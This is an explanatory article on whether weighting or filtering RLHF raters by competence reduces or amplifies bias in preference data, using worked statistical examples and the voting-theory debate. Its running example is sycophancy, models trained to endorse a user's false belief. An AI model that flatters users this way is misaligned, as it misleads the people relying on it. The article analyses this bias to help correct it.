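# When weighting raters by competence corrects bias in AI preference data and when it amplifies it

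## Preference data and the idea of weighting people by competence

Preference data record which of two AI answers a person preferred, or what score the person gave each. Developers use these data to train large language models to give answers that people like, in a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The people who judge the answers are called raters, annotators or labelers. Some raters know more than others or take more care, and developers often drop or give less weight to those they consider less competent. Whether this reduces bias in the data depends on which mistakes the less competent raters make, and on whether the more competent raters make them too. Political theorists have argued over a very similar question about voters.

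### How comparisons become a trained model

A rater reads a question with two answers and picks the better one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), gives an example from the public dataset PRISM. A user asks whether the model knows who the South African president is. One answer is just the name Jacob Zuma. The other gives the name Cyril Ramaphosa and includes advice to check a recent source, since office-holders change. The rater chose the second.

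Interfaces differ in how much they let a rater express. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, which shares the survey's title, describes a five-point scale with a tie in the middle and an eight-point scale that doesn't allow ties. Developers may still reduce the result to a single bit, A won or B won, before training on it. Lambert also stresses that the winning answer may not be good, since the rater only preferred it to the alternative shown and both may have been wrong.

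From many such records the developer fits a reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score, its reward. The usual assumption is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

The log-odds of preferring A equal r(A) − r(B). Equal rewards give a 50% chance, a difference of 1 gives about 73%, and a difference of 2 about 88%. The developer adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. In the simplest case, with many judgments on one pair, the fitted difference is the log-odds of the observed share. If 60% of raters chose A, the difference is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4. The calculation doesn't include raters' reasons, so the fitted reward model is the same whether they prefer an answer for its accuracy or, equally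 often, for its flattery.

The developer then trains the language model to produce answers with high reward, subtracting a penalty for drifting from the model's starting behaviour. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that when the penalty is weak, even a small gap in reward can move a large amount of probability from one answer to another. Some developers skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons, a method called direct preference optimization. This method makes the same Bradley–Terry assumption, so skewed judgments are a problem there as well.

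Halpern and colleagues observe that the standard procedure treats raters as interchangeable and their disagreements as noisy measurements of one underlying truth. Competence weighting also assumes one underlying truth, but it gives more weight to more competent raters.

### Noise, bias and competence

Competence here means how reliably a rater's judgments match the correct judgment, where there is one. *Plural Voting for the Twenty-first Century*, the philosopher Mulligan's defence of weighted voting, defines a voter's competence as the probability of choosing the correct alternative. Neither definition applies to questions without a correct answer, such as which of two jokes is funnier. A "competence" score on such items would mostly measure whether a rater shares the developer's taste.

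Sycophancy is a case where a correct judgment does exist. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) defines it as the tendency to endorse a user's false belief when the prompt signals that belief. Suppose a user asks why the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. Answer A says that the wall is exceptionally wide. Answer B politely says that nobody can see the wall from there. Raters should prefer B because it is correct.

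Some raters will choose A because they misclick, skim, or have stopped paying attention. These errors are noise, since they don't consistently favor one kind of answer and are independent across raters. A rater who chooses at random picks A half the time, and would reject an agreeable answer just as often when the user was right. Random choices move the result towards an even split but never past it, so B still comes out ahead with enough judgments.

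Other raters will choose A because they too believe that the wall is visible from the Moon. This is bias, an error in the same direction across many judgments. If better-informed raters know the truth and choose B, the bias is concentrated, meaning that it occurs mainly among less competent raters. But a rater may also know that the belief is false and still prefer A because it feels kinder to the user. Shapira and colleagues suggest both causes, the rater's own misconception and a preference for answers that seem supportive or save the user's face. Knowing the facts protects against the misconception, but there is no obvious reason why it should protect against the preference for kindness. If competent raters have that preference too, the bias is shared.

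Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) make the same distinction between noise and bias in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, a paper on whether stressful working conditions change what raters reward. Independent errors centred on the true preference fade as the dataset grows, but a persistent shift in one direction remains even if every rater works alone. They add that the usual quality check, which measures how well raters agree, does not remove a bias that raters share, because people who make the same mistake agree with each other.

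Whether raters reward flattery, as in the sycophancy example, depends on the setting. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) ties the direction and size of the bias towards agreement to factors such as whether the user's claim is valid, the subject, and how the developer collects the judgments.

A competence score also doesn't show whether a rater's mistakes are random or systematic. Suppose two raters each take a test of 100 gold questions, whose answers the developer has fixed in advance, and each gets 80 right. One rater's mistakes are scattered at random, while the other's all fall on items where a user states a false belief. Any rule based only on the score gives the two raters the same weight. If the test contained no false-belief items, the second rater would get a perfect score.

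### Three ways to change a rater's influence

The crudest way to reweight raters is filtering, which gives some of them a weight of zero. A developer can mix gold questions into the work and discard everything from raters who score below a pass mark, or screen raters with an entrance test before the work begins. Filtering is easy to run and explain, but it throws away a weak rater's correct judgments along with the wrong ones.

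A developer can instead keep every rater and weight individual judgments unequally. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, note that ordinary training treats a three-to-two split among five raters exactly like a unanimous vote. Their method first estimates how often each rater reports A, B or a tie when the true preference is A, B or a tie, and condenses these rates into a reliability score. It then measures how strongly the reliable raters agree on each pair. With five equally reliable raters, a unanimous vote gets an agreement score of 1 and a three-to-two vote about 0.03. Finally, the method converts the agreement score into a training weight of at least one half, so the contested pair has less influence but still counts.

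Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, estimate the chance that each judgment is correct. Let η be the rater's estimated reliability and p the probability that the model in training currently gives to the rater's choice. The judgment's chance of being correct is then

w = pη / (pη + (1 − p)(1 − η))

For a rater with η = 0.8, w is 0.8 when the model favors neither option (p = 0.5). If the model now gives the rater's choice a probability of only 0.1, w drops to about 0.31, and training then leans towards the opposite preference. The rater's reliability becomes the average w over all their judgments, and the cycle repeats. Cao and colleagues trace the idea to a 1979 method by Dawid and Skene for estimating the truth and the reliability of observers together. This approach needs no gold questions, but "reliable" then means roughly "in agreement with the other raters and the model", which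 is the same as "correct" only if the others are mostly right.

The remaining approach builds reliability into the Bradley–Terry formula. Liu and colleagues describe a version in which each rater has a parameter β that multiplies the reward difference:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−β(r(A) − r(B)))

A rater with β = 0 picks between the two answers at random. When the answers' rewards differ by 1, a rater with β = 1 picks the better answer 73% of the time, and a rater with β = 3 does so about 95% of the time. When the developer fits the rewards and the β values together, raters with a low β have little effect on the rewards.

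Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026) let each rater's parameter go below zero in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, a paper on training simulated robots. The method can then learn from a rater who consistently picks the worse answer by flipping their judgments, whereas filtering would discard them. But reversing the sign of every reward and every rater's parameter leaves all the probabilities unchanged. The comparisons alone therefore cannot show which raters are reliable and which are adversarial, so the method needs the reliable ones to outnumber the adversarial ones.

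A single β per person is also crude. Liu and colleagues note that the same rater may be dependable on some kinds of prompt and much less so on others. The limitation is greater for sycophancy, because β only stretches or shrinks a rater's response to every difference in reward. It can't represent someone who judges well in general but leans towards whichever answer agrees with the user. If most raters lean that way, the rewards will reflect that bias, and the raters who share it will look reliable.

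### The older dispute about voters

Most citizens know little about most public policy, which seems bad for democracy. The optimistic reply, called the miracle of aggregation, is that if uninformed voters err at random, their errors cancel and a well-informed minority decides the outcome. Imagine a million voters choosing between two policies, of whom 100,000 know which is better and the rest toss coins. The coin-tossers split about 450,000 each way, give or take a few hundred, and the better policy wins with roughly 55% of the vote. On this view, ignorance does almost no harm, and there is no need to silence or discount anybody.

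In *Majorities Against Utility* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan rejects the optimists' premise that voters' errors cancel out. He argues that the errors are systematic, so they compound. He had made the same case for a general audience in Cato Unbound's *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (2006), using the public's beliefs about economics as his main example. In the imaginary electorate above, the worse policy wins once more than about 56% of the uninformed lean towards it, even if every informed voter chooses the better one.

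Caplan concedes that a slightly biased electorate can still get a yes-or-no choice right. For example, voters who are a little too hawkish will still reject a war that is plainly a bad idea. But when the choice is a matter of degree, such as how much to spend, any bias shifts the outcome. In AI training, fitting a reward model to individual judgments is closer to the spending decision. The reward depends on the share of raters who chose each answer as well as on which answer won, so a bias too weak to change the winner still changes the reward. Halpern and colleagues note that many developers first reduce each pair to its majority verdict. This makes the procedure more like a yes-or-no vote, where a weak bias may do no harm but a bias strong enough to change the majority determines the whole verdict.

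If uninformed voters' errors do not cancel, it is natural to consider giving those voters less influence, an idea much older than Caplan's book. In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), the philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that nearly everyone should have a voice, but not an equal one. He proposed two or more votes for people whose education or occupation indicated greater competence, including university graduates, members of the liberal professions and, after perhaps three years in the job, foremen and bankers. He thought wealth was far too poor a measure to use except as a stopgap. Occupation was also a makeshift, used because there was no trustworthy system of examinations, and he wanted voluntary examinations so that even the poorest citizen could qualify for extra votes by passing.

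Mill's scheme has two features that the ordinary filtering of raters lacks. First, Mill treated having a smaller say as entirely different from having none. He would have denied the vote to people who could not read, write or do simple arithmetic, but everyone above that low bar would have had at least one vote, with more for those who knew more. Second, he limited the extra votes so that the educated could never outweigh everyone else put together. He worried that the uneducated majority would pass laws in the interest of their own class, and he saw that the educated might do the same if they had the power. Mill was concerned more with interests than with mistaken beliefs, but a similar worry applies to raters, because a group that knows more than others can still have its own slant.

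The miracle of aggregation, Caplan's objection and Mill's ceiling correspond to three conditions in preference data. In the first, the less competent raters' errors are only noise, so there is no bias to remove. Reweighting then doesn't change the order of the answers. It can sharpen the estimated rewards, but it leaves less data if the developer discards judgments.

The bias may instead be concentrated among the less competent, as when only poorly informed raters believe that the wall is visible from the Moon. Giving those raters less influence moves the average judgment towards the truth. Mill's extra votes suit this case best, and developers implicitly assume it when they expect a competence filter to remove bias.

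Competent raters may share the bias. If they lean towards the agreeable answer as strongly as everyone else, reweighting leaves the bias unchanged. If they lean towards it more strongly, giving them more weight increases the bias. Agreement among the remaining raters may well rise at the same time, making the data look cleaner even though they are more biased.

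## What reweighting does to the average judgment

Suppose that raters score the flattering answer about the Great Wall from 0 to 100, and that it deserves a 20. Each rater's score is the sum of three parts:

score = truth + b + noise

The rater's bias, b, is the average amount by which they would miss the truth if they could score the answer afresh many times. A rater with b = +10 gives the answer about 30. The noise differs from one attempt to the next and averages zero. The developer gives each rater a weight w, multiplies each score by its rater's weight, adds the results and divides by the total weight. In a filter, every w is 0 or 1.

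### The covariance condition

The truth is the same for every rater, so the weights don't affect it. The noise averages zero as long as the weights don't depend on it. What remains is the weighted average of the biases, mean(w × b) / mean(w). The covariance of w and b is mean(w × b) − mean(w) × mean(b), and substituting it gives

bias of the weighted average = mean(b) + Cov(w, b) / mean(w)

The term mean(b) is the bias when every rater counts equally, and the rest is the shift that the weights cause. The shift is upward if raters with larger weights have higher biases, and downward if they have lower ones. Reweighting reduces the size of the bias only if the shift has the opposite sign to mean(b) and is less than twice its size. If the original bias is +6, a shift of −6 removes it, a shift of −12 leaves an equally large bias of −6, and a larger negative shift makes the bias worse.

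Competence doesn't appear in the formula and matters only through its relation to b.

Survey statisticians use the same algebra for people who don't reply. In *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, Meng (2018) writes the gap between the average answer in a dataset and the average answer in the whole population as the covariance between being in the dataset and the answer, divided by the share of the population in the dataset. This is exact and needs no assumption about how people got into the data. Meng also extends it to weights of any size.

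A survey aims to estimate the population's own average, so mean(b) is absent and any covariance is pure error. Raters, by contrast, may be wrong about the truth as a group, and a covariance can then cancel part of that error. But some rating tasks are closer to the survey case. Liu and colleagues regard it as an open question whether RLHF should estimate the average preference, the preferences of subgroups or those of individuals. If the aim is the average taste of the whole pool, mean(b) is zero by definition, and reweighting can only leave the average unchanged or move it off target.

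Non-response acts as an unplanned filter, and two small Swedish surveys show that the number of people lost can matter less than the covariance between replying and the quantity being measured. In *Empirical Study on the Size of Nonresponse Bias*, Flygare and Hedlin wrote to 500 residents of the town of Solna, whose incomes they already had from the tax agency. About 41% replied. The average income was about 352,000 kronor in the sample and 383,000 among those who replied, roughly 9% too high. Reweighting the replies by age did not help. They also surveyed the 82 staff of a university department, and only 28% answered, but the average salary was 45,012 among those who answered and 45,100 among those who didn't. With only 23 replies, the match may be partly luck, but it is what the formula predicts when replying is unrelated to salary.

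Meng also splits the shift into factors, which makes it easier to judge how much a filter could do. Applied to raters, the split is

shift = correlation of w and b × (SD of w / mean of w) × SD of b

where SD is the standard deviation. For a filter that keeps a fraction f of the raters, the middle factor is √((1 − f)/f). It is 0.33 when the developer drops a tenth of the raters and 1.22 when the developer drops 60%. A filter that removes only the bottom tenth can therefore move the average by at most a third of the standard deviation of the raters' biases, for better or worse. A severe filter can do much more in either direction.

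### Five cases with 100 raters

In this example, a pool has 60 less competent raters and 40 more competent ones. Raters within each group have the same bias, and the developer drops the less competent group. Bias is measured in points on the 100-point scale.

| Bias of the 60 less competent | Bias of the 40 more competent | Average bias with all 100 | Shift from dropping the 60 | Average bias of the remaining 40 |
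|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| +10 | 0 | +6 | −6 | 0 |
| +10 | +10 | +10 | 0 | +10 |
| 0 | +10 | +4 | +6 | +10 |
| −10 | +10 | −2 | +12 | +10 |

In the case (+10, 0), the bias is concentrated in the less competent raters, so dropping them reduces the average bias from 6 to 0. Halving their weight would leave a bias of 4.3.

In the case (+10, +10), the bias is shared equally, so weight and bias are uncorrelated and no set of weights changes the average.

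The case (0, +10) is less familiar but plausible. Experienced raters might have come to prefer long, carefully hedged answers, a preference newcomers don't share. The newcomers dilute this bias, so removing them raises the average bias from 4 to 10.

Of the four cases with biased raters, (−10, +10) has the smallest average bias before the filter and changes most. Every rater is off by 10 points, but the two groups err in opposite directions, so the average of all 100 is only 2 points too low. Dropping the 60 raters who score too low leaves only those who score too high. This shifts the average by +12, which opposes the original bias of −2 but is six times as large, so the remaining average is 10 points too high.

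A gentler weighting would have worked here. If the developer cuts the weight of the less competent raters to two-thirds, their total weight equals that of the other group and the bias disappears. At four-ninths the bias is +2, as large as it was at the start but in the opposite direction, and any lower weight makes it larger still. A filter that shifts weight in the right direction can therefore still increase bias by shifting too much.

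Dropping the more biased raters can also make the average more biased. If the 60 less competent raters have a bias of −20 and the other 40 have a bias of +10, the average of all 100 is −8. Dropping the less competent group moves the average to +10, which is further from zero, even though that group was twice as biased. When two groups of these sizes are biased in opposite directions, the filter helps only if the less competent group is more than 2.3 times as biased as the other. The filtered average has the bias of the remaining raters, so the useful comparison is between them and the whole pool, though developers more naturally compare the raters they keep with the ones they drop.

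The same raters can also fall into different rows of the table for different questions. Meng stresses that data quality is always relative to a purpose, so a dataset that is excellent for one purpose can be useless for another. A filter based on factual knowledge might, with the same weights, remove a concentrated bias about astronomy and strengthen a bias in tone.

A developer can't tell from the scores alone which row applies. The developer can observe the shift, which is the difference between the weighted and unweighted averages, apart from noise. But the cases (0, +10) and (−10, 0) both produce a gap of 10 points between the groups and a shift of +6, and in the second the filter removes a bias of −6. To tell them apart, the developer needs an independent source of the truth. Meng had the same problem with opinion polls and could measure their bias only once the election results were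 in. Gold questions can provide this information for raters if the questions cover the kind of item on which the bias occurs.

### Random error in small and large pools

If nobody is biased, the average of 100 scores still differs from the truth by some random amount, and the standard error measures the typical size of that difference. For n independent raters whose noise has the same standard deviation, the standard error is that standard deviation divided by √n. If the standard deviation is 20 points, the standard error is 20/√100 = 2.0 for the full pool and 20/√40 = 3.2 for the 40 raters the filter keeps. With no bias to remove, the filter only makes the average less precise.

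The less competent may well be noisier, though. Let the deviations be 30 for them and 10 for the others. The standard error of the plain average is then

√(60 × 30² + 40 × 10²) / 100 = 2.4

and that of the 40 alone is 10/√40 = 1.6. This time the filter helps, because the 60 were adding more noise than information. With groups of these sizes, dropping the less competent improves precision only if their deviation is more than about 1.9 times that of the others.

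Dropping them is still not the best choice. The most precise weighted average of independent, unbiased scores uses inverse-variance weights, which means that each rater's weight is proportional to 1 divided by the square of their standard deviation. Here the weights are in the ratio 1/900 to 1/100, or 1 to 9. The less competent keep about 14% of the total weight, and the standard error is

1 / √(60/900 + 40/100) = 1.5

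Every rater adds a positive term to the sum under the root, so even a very noisy rater improves the result a little. The advantage over the filter is modest in this example, and it depends on the developer knowing the deviations and on the raters' errors being independent, which the next section discusses.

The standard errors for all these cases are below, with a pool a hundred times larger for comparison.

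| Pool | SD of less and more competent | Everyone equal | Only the more competent | Inverse-variance weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 raters | 20 and 20 | 2.0 | 3.2 | 2.0 |
| 100 raters | 30 and 10 | 2.4 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 10,000 raters | 20 and 20 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| 10,000 raters | 30 and 10 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.15 |

In the large pool, every method comes within a fraction of a point of the truth, and the errors approach zero as the pool grows. But the biases in the earlier table would be the same with 10,000 raters or ten million. The claim that competence weighting does nothing against noise is therefore right about bias and, in practice, about large pools. It is wrong about small pools, where the choice of weights can make the average noticeably better or worse.

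It isn't always obvious which kind of pool a developer has. A single answer may get only five scores, and if their standard deviation is 20, their average has a standard error of 8.9. But a reward model learns from many answers at once, so when it learns something general, such as how much raters dislike rudeness, it uses thousands of judgments and the noise mostly averages out. The relevant pool may be only those five people if the model is learning whether one obscure claim is true.

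Inverse-variance weights don't protect against bias and can make it worse. They give more weight to consistent raters, including those who reliably score flattering answers 10 points too high. In the case (0, +10), with standard deviations of 30 and 10, the weights that minimize noise are 1 and 9, and they raise the average bias from 4 to 8.6.

The formula for the shift also works when raters choose between two answers instead of scoring them. If a choice of the flattering answer counts as 1 and a choice of the correct answer counts as 0, the average is the share of raters who chose flattery. If 70% of the 60 less competent raters and 30% of the 40 more competent raters choose it, the overall share is 54%. Dropping the less competent raters lowers that share to 30%, and the correct answer wins. If the two groups' shares are instead 45% and 60%, the same filter raises the overall share choosing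 flattery from 51% to 60%.

Noisy scores are centred on the truth, but random choices pull the average towards an even split. Suppose the 60 raters toss coins and 90% of the 40 choose the correct answer. The correct answer gets about 66% of the votes in the full pool and 90% once the filter keeps only the 40. It wins either way, but filtering more than triples the fitted difference in reward, from about 0.7 to 2.2. Adding more raters in the same proportions would not close that gap.

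### Effective sample size

Unequal weights usually cost precision, and survey statisticians express the cost as a number of people. *balance* (2023), a paper on a software package for correcting unrepresentative samples, describes the effective sample size as the number of independent observations that would give the same variance as the weighted sample. The usual formula, due to the statistician Leslie Kish, is

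effective sample size = n / (1 + CV²)

where CV is the standard deviation of the weights divided by their mean. If the developer counts the 40 more competent raters double, the 100 raters are worth 89. Weights of 1 and 9 reduce them to 53, and dropping the 60 leaves 40.

Kish's formula assumes that the weights are unrelated to the answers, as *balance* notes, and in its simple form it also treats all raters as equally noisy. That is why the weights of 1 and 9 reduced the standard error from 2.4 to 1.5 when the less competent raters were three times as noisy, despite an effective sample size of only 53. If all the raters had a standard deviation of 20, the same weights would raise the standard error from 2.0 to 2.7. The effective sample size is best read as a measure of the precision lost by weighting if competence is unrelated to noise. It doesn't show whether the weights reduce bias.

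Weighting can shrink a survey's effective sample size and still leave most of its bias. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three American surveys with official counts of first vaccine doses. The Census Bureau's Household Pulse survey had about 75,000 responses per wave and weighted them by education, age, sex, race and state. The weights reduced its effective sample size to roughly 16,000 by Kish's measure, yet in May 2021 the survey still overestimated vaccination by 14 percentage points. An Axios and Ipsos poll with about 1,000 responses per wave and weights that varied little came much closer. Bradley and colleagues attribute its accuracy more to careful recruitment than to later adjustment.

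They also calculated an effective sample size that includes bias, defined as the size of a simple random sample whose average would have the same mean squared error (squared bias plus squared standard error). By this measure, a survey of Facebook users with 250,000 responses a week had an effective sample size of less than 10 in April 2021. Meng had found a similar reduction for the 2016 presidential election, where a bias as large as the one in a major survey would reduce the effective sample size of 2.3 million responses to about 400. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) repeats the calculation for the 2024 election and finds that effective sample size fell by more than 99% in the biggest states.

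The same calculation puts bias and noise on one scale, the effective number of unbiased raters. If each rater's judgments have a standard deviation of 20, this number is 400 divided by the mean squared error of the average. In the case (+10, 0), the full pool of 100 has a bias of 6 and a standard error of 2, so it is equivalent to 400/(36 + 4) = 10 unbiased raters. Dropping the 60 biased raters raises this to 40. In the case (0, +10), the full pool is equivalent to 20 unbiased raters, and dropping the same 60 reduces this to fewer than 4.

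Hiring more raters does little to make up for wrong weights. In the case (+10, 0), the average from a pool of 10,000 raters in the same proportions is as accurate as one from 11 unbiased raters, barely better than the average from the pool of 100. But the standard error falls from 2.0 to 0.2, so the developer would have far more confidence in an average that is still 6 points off. Meng calls this the big data paradox.

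When the bias is small, filtering out less competent raters reduces the total error only if the pool is large. Suppose that the less competent raters are biased by 1 point and the others not at all, again with standard deviations of 20. Dropping the less competent raters removes an average bias of 0.6. In a pool of 100, this increases the total error, because the squared bias falls by 0.36 while the squared standard error rises from 4 to 10. The filter reduces the total error only in pools of more than about 1,700 raters. With a concentrated bias of 10 points, the break-even pool is only 17 raters.

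## Choosing the weights when errors are correlated or competence is unknown

Inverse-variance weights for scores and a similar rule for choices between two answers require independent errors and known competence. Neither condition is safe to assume, because raters with the same training often make the same mistakes, and developers usually have to estimate competence from a short test or from how often raters agree.

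### Independent raters of known accuracy

Suppose that one of two answers is correct, that each is equally likely to be correct before anybody votes, and that a rater picks the correct one with probability p. A vote for A from a rater with p = 0.9 is nine times as likely if A is correct as if B is, so it multiplies the odds in favor of A by 0.9/0.1 = 9. A vote from a rater with p = 0.6 multiplies them by only 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. If the raters err independently, the developer can multiply all these factors together. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, in which each vote has the weight

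w = log(p / (1 − p))

The answer with the larger total is more likely to be correct. Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, state that no other rule picks the correct answer more often under these assumptions, and cite Nitzan and Paroush (1982) for the proof.

With natural logarithms, a rater with competence 0.9 gets a weight of 2.20, and a rater at 0.6 gets 0.41. One rater at 0.9 outvotes three at 0.6, whose combined weight is 1.22. When the three all disagree with the one, the one has a 73% chance of being right. It takes six raters at 0.6 to outvote one at 0.9. A rater at 0.5 gets a weight of zero. A rater who is right only a quarter of the time gets −1.10, so their vote for A counts as evidence for B.

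Shapley and Grofman give an example with two raters who are each right 90% of the time and three who are each right 60% of the time. A simple majority of the five is right 87.7% of the time, which is worse than either of the best raters alone. Log-odds weights raise this to 92.7%. With these weights, the two best raters decide when they agree, and a majority of the other three breaks the tie when they don't. Keeping only the two best raters would mean breaking their ties with a coin flip, and the result would be right 90% of the time.

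Many other weights produce the same verdicts in this example. The two best raters could have 47% of the total weight each and the others 2% each, or the two best could have a third each and the others a ninth each. A developer who only needs a verdict can therefore misjudge competence somewhat without changing the result. Rewards fitted to the weighted shares are more sensitive to the weights. If the two best raters choose A and the other three choose B, A's share is 94% with the first set of weights and 67% with the second, and the fitted differences in reward are 2.75 and 0.69 respectively.

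### Correlated errors

Raters who learned a subject from the same textbook may make correlated errors, all overrating one answer and all underrating the next. Unlike noise, these errors don't cancel among the raters who judge the same item. But their direction can change from item to item, which distinguishes them from bias, so they may still average out over many items.

Suppose three competent raters each have an error variance of 1, and the errors of any two of them have a correlation of 0.8. A fourth rater is less competent, with an error variance of 2, but makes errors that are independent of the others'. The table compares four ways to weight their scores.

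| Method | Weights (three competent raters, then the less competent one) | Variance of the average |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the less competent rater | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.867 |
| Weight by accuracy alone | 1, 1, 1, 0.5 | 0.678 |
| Equal weights | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.613 |
| Best weights | 1, 1, 1, 1.3 | 0.605 |

Weighting by accuracy does worse than ignoring accuracy, and the filter does worst. The best weights give the less competent rater 30% of the total and each competent rater 23%, because the competent raters' scores largely duplicate one another, while the less competent rater's score adds new information. A developer who assumed independence would also be overconfident, calculating a variance of 0.286 for the accuracy weights, less than half the actual figure.

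With these variances, the less competent rater should get more weight than any single competent one when the correlation exceeds 0.5. At 0.5, equal weights are best. Below 0.5, each competent rater should get more weight than the less competent one, but by a smaller margin than the accuracy weights give.

For choices between two answers, Shapley and Grofman suggest grouping raters whose errors are correlated into blocs. The developer finds the best rule within each bloc, works out the bloc's accuracy under that rule, and gives it the log-odds weight for that accuracy. Three raters with accuracy 0.9 who always vote alike form a single bloc with accuracy 0.9 and a weight of 2.20, whereas counting them separately would give them a combined weight of 6.59. Two independent raters with accuracy 0.8 have a combined weight of 2.77, so they should outvote the three, although each is less competent.

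Shapley and Grofman also construct a case in which unanimous agreement is evidence of error. One of three raters is always wrong, but nobody knows which one, and the other two are each right with a fairly high probability. A unanimous verdict must therefore be wrong, so the developer does best to reverse it, but to follow a two-to-one majority. No set of weights could produce this rule, though real raters seldom behave this way.

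Adding more raters from the same background doesn't solve the problem. In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) calculate how many independent sources would be as informative as a group of dependent ones. If J raters have equal variances and every pair has the same correlation ρ, the equivalent number of independent raters is

n = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

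As the number of raters J grows, the equivalent number of independent raters n approaches but never exceeds 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between their errors. With a correlation of 0.8, three raters are equivalent to 1.15 independent ones and a hundred are equivalent to 1.247, just below the limit of 1.25. Even a correlation of 0.1 limits a pool of any size to the equivalent of ten independent raters. Clemen and Winkler call such upper bounds "remarkably low".

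Experts' judgments can be highly correlated. Broomell and Budescu, in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, cite a study in which thirteen managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast its yearly advertising pages, and their forecasts had an average correlation of 0.60. Other studies they cite found correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine and 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling. Forecasts can also correlate because experts are right together, so these figures are only a rough guide to how often experts err together. Broomell and Budescu trace the correlations to shared training, data and methods. A competence filter might increase all three, for instance if most of the raters who pass a test have the same degree. Broomell and Budescu also report Hogarth's finding that adding an expert who lowers the group's average correlation helps more than adding the most accurate candidate.

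Developers also use AI models as judges, and *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how often such judges make the same mistakes. Nine models from seven families read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli took the majority answer of 100 people as correct. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine judges worth 2.18 independent ones. Adding more judges with the same correlation would raise that number to at most about 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, while independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. The models' majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8% of the time. A majority vote of independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right about 94% of the time.

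*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a similar loss for ten AI judges, which provided only as much evidence as 3.51 independent judges, even when their vote was unanimous. Using models from different families, different prompts or different training seeds did not eliminate the shared errors. Human raters may well be less alike than these models, but choosing a varied group of raters does not prove that their errors are independent.

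Shared bias can also mislead a developer who checks the data repeatedly. Suppose a rater has chosen the longer of two answers, and the developer asks five reviewers, each assumed to be 80% accurate, whether the choice was right. If the developer treats their judgments as independent, each approval multiplies the odds that the choice was right by four, so five approvals turn even odds into about 1,000 to 1. But if the reviewers all like long answers and would have approved the choice whether or not it was right, their approvals are no evidence. Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, prove that a method which treats such judgments as independent can become arbitrarily confident in a wrong label.

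Their alternative tracks two possible explanations for the approvals, that the label is correct or that a shared bias supports it. When further reviews can't distinguish between them, the method can obtain a completely new label or send the item to an arbitrator. In their experiments, tracking label and bias jointly reduced the expected loss from errors and checking by 4.65% on average, compared with estimating each separately. The gain is modest, and the method needs a model of the possible biases from the start.

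### Estimating competence without known answers

The developer also needs to know how competent each rater is. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, had this problem with medical records, where they wanted to estimate observers' error rates although nobody knew the patient's true response. Their algorithm estimates the answers from the raters and the raters from the answers, in turn:

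1. Start with a provisional answer to each comparison, usually the share of votes. If three of five raters chose A, then A starts with a 60% chance of being correct.
2. Estimate a table of error rates for each rater, called a confusion matrix, which records how often the rater reports A or B when A is correct and when B is correct. Comparisons count fractionally, so the one above counts as 0.6 of a case where A is correct and 0.4 of a case where B is.
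3. Estimate how often each answer is correct across the whole dataset.
4. Recalculate each answer's chance of being correct. To do this, take the overall rate from step 3, multiply it by the rate at which each rater gives the vote they gave when that answer is correct, and divide by the total for all the answers.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the estimates stop changing.

For example, suppose the algorithm currently estimates one rater's accuracy at 90% and two others' at 60%, and A and B are correct equally often. The first rater chooses A and the other two choose B. Then A gets 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144 and B gets 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036, so A has an 80% chance of being correct. In the next cycle, the first rater gets credit for 0.8 of a correct judgment and each of the others for 0.2. When each rater is equally accurate whether A or B is correct, as here, step 4 is the log-odds rule with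 estimated accuracies in place of known ones.

Weighting raters by estimated competence works well when their errors are independent. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated twelve annotators, two of whom were usually wrong, with five judgments per item. The majority vote recovered 87.3% of the true labels, a simple reliability weighting 88.1%, and Dawid and Skene's method 94.4%. With mediocre annotators in place of the two bad ones and three judgments per item, the reliability weighting did no better than the majority vote, at 85.4%, while Dawid and Skene's method reached 88.7%. One likely reason is that simple weights rarely overturn a majority. If each rater's weight is their accuracy, a rater with accuracy 0.9 cannot outvote two with accuracy 0.6, but with log-odds weights they can.

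Huang and colleagues used the algorithm on real preference data, as the first step of the training method described earlier. The 227 raters in the MultiPref dataset had an average reliability of 0.646, on a scale where choosing randomly among A, B and a tie would score about 0.33. Most raters scored between 0.5 and 0.8. Those below 0.4 had mostly judged very few comparisons, so their low scores reflected a lack of data more than proven incompetence. Dropping the lowest scorers would have removed many newcomers.

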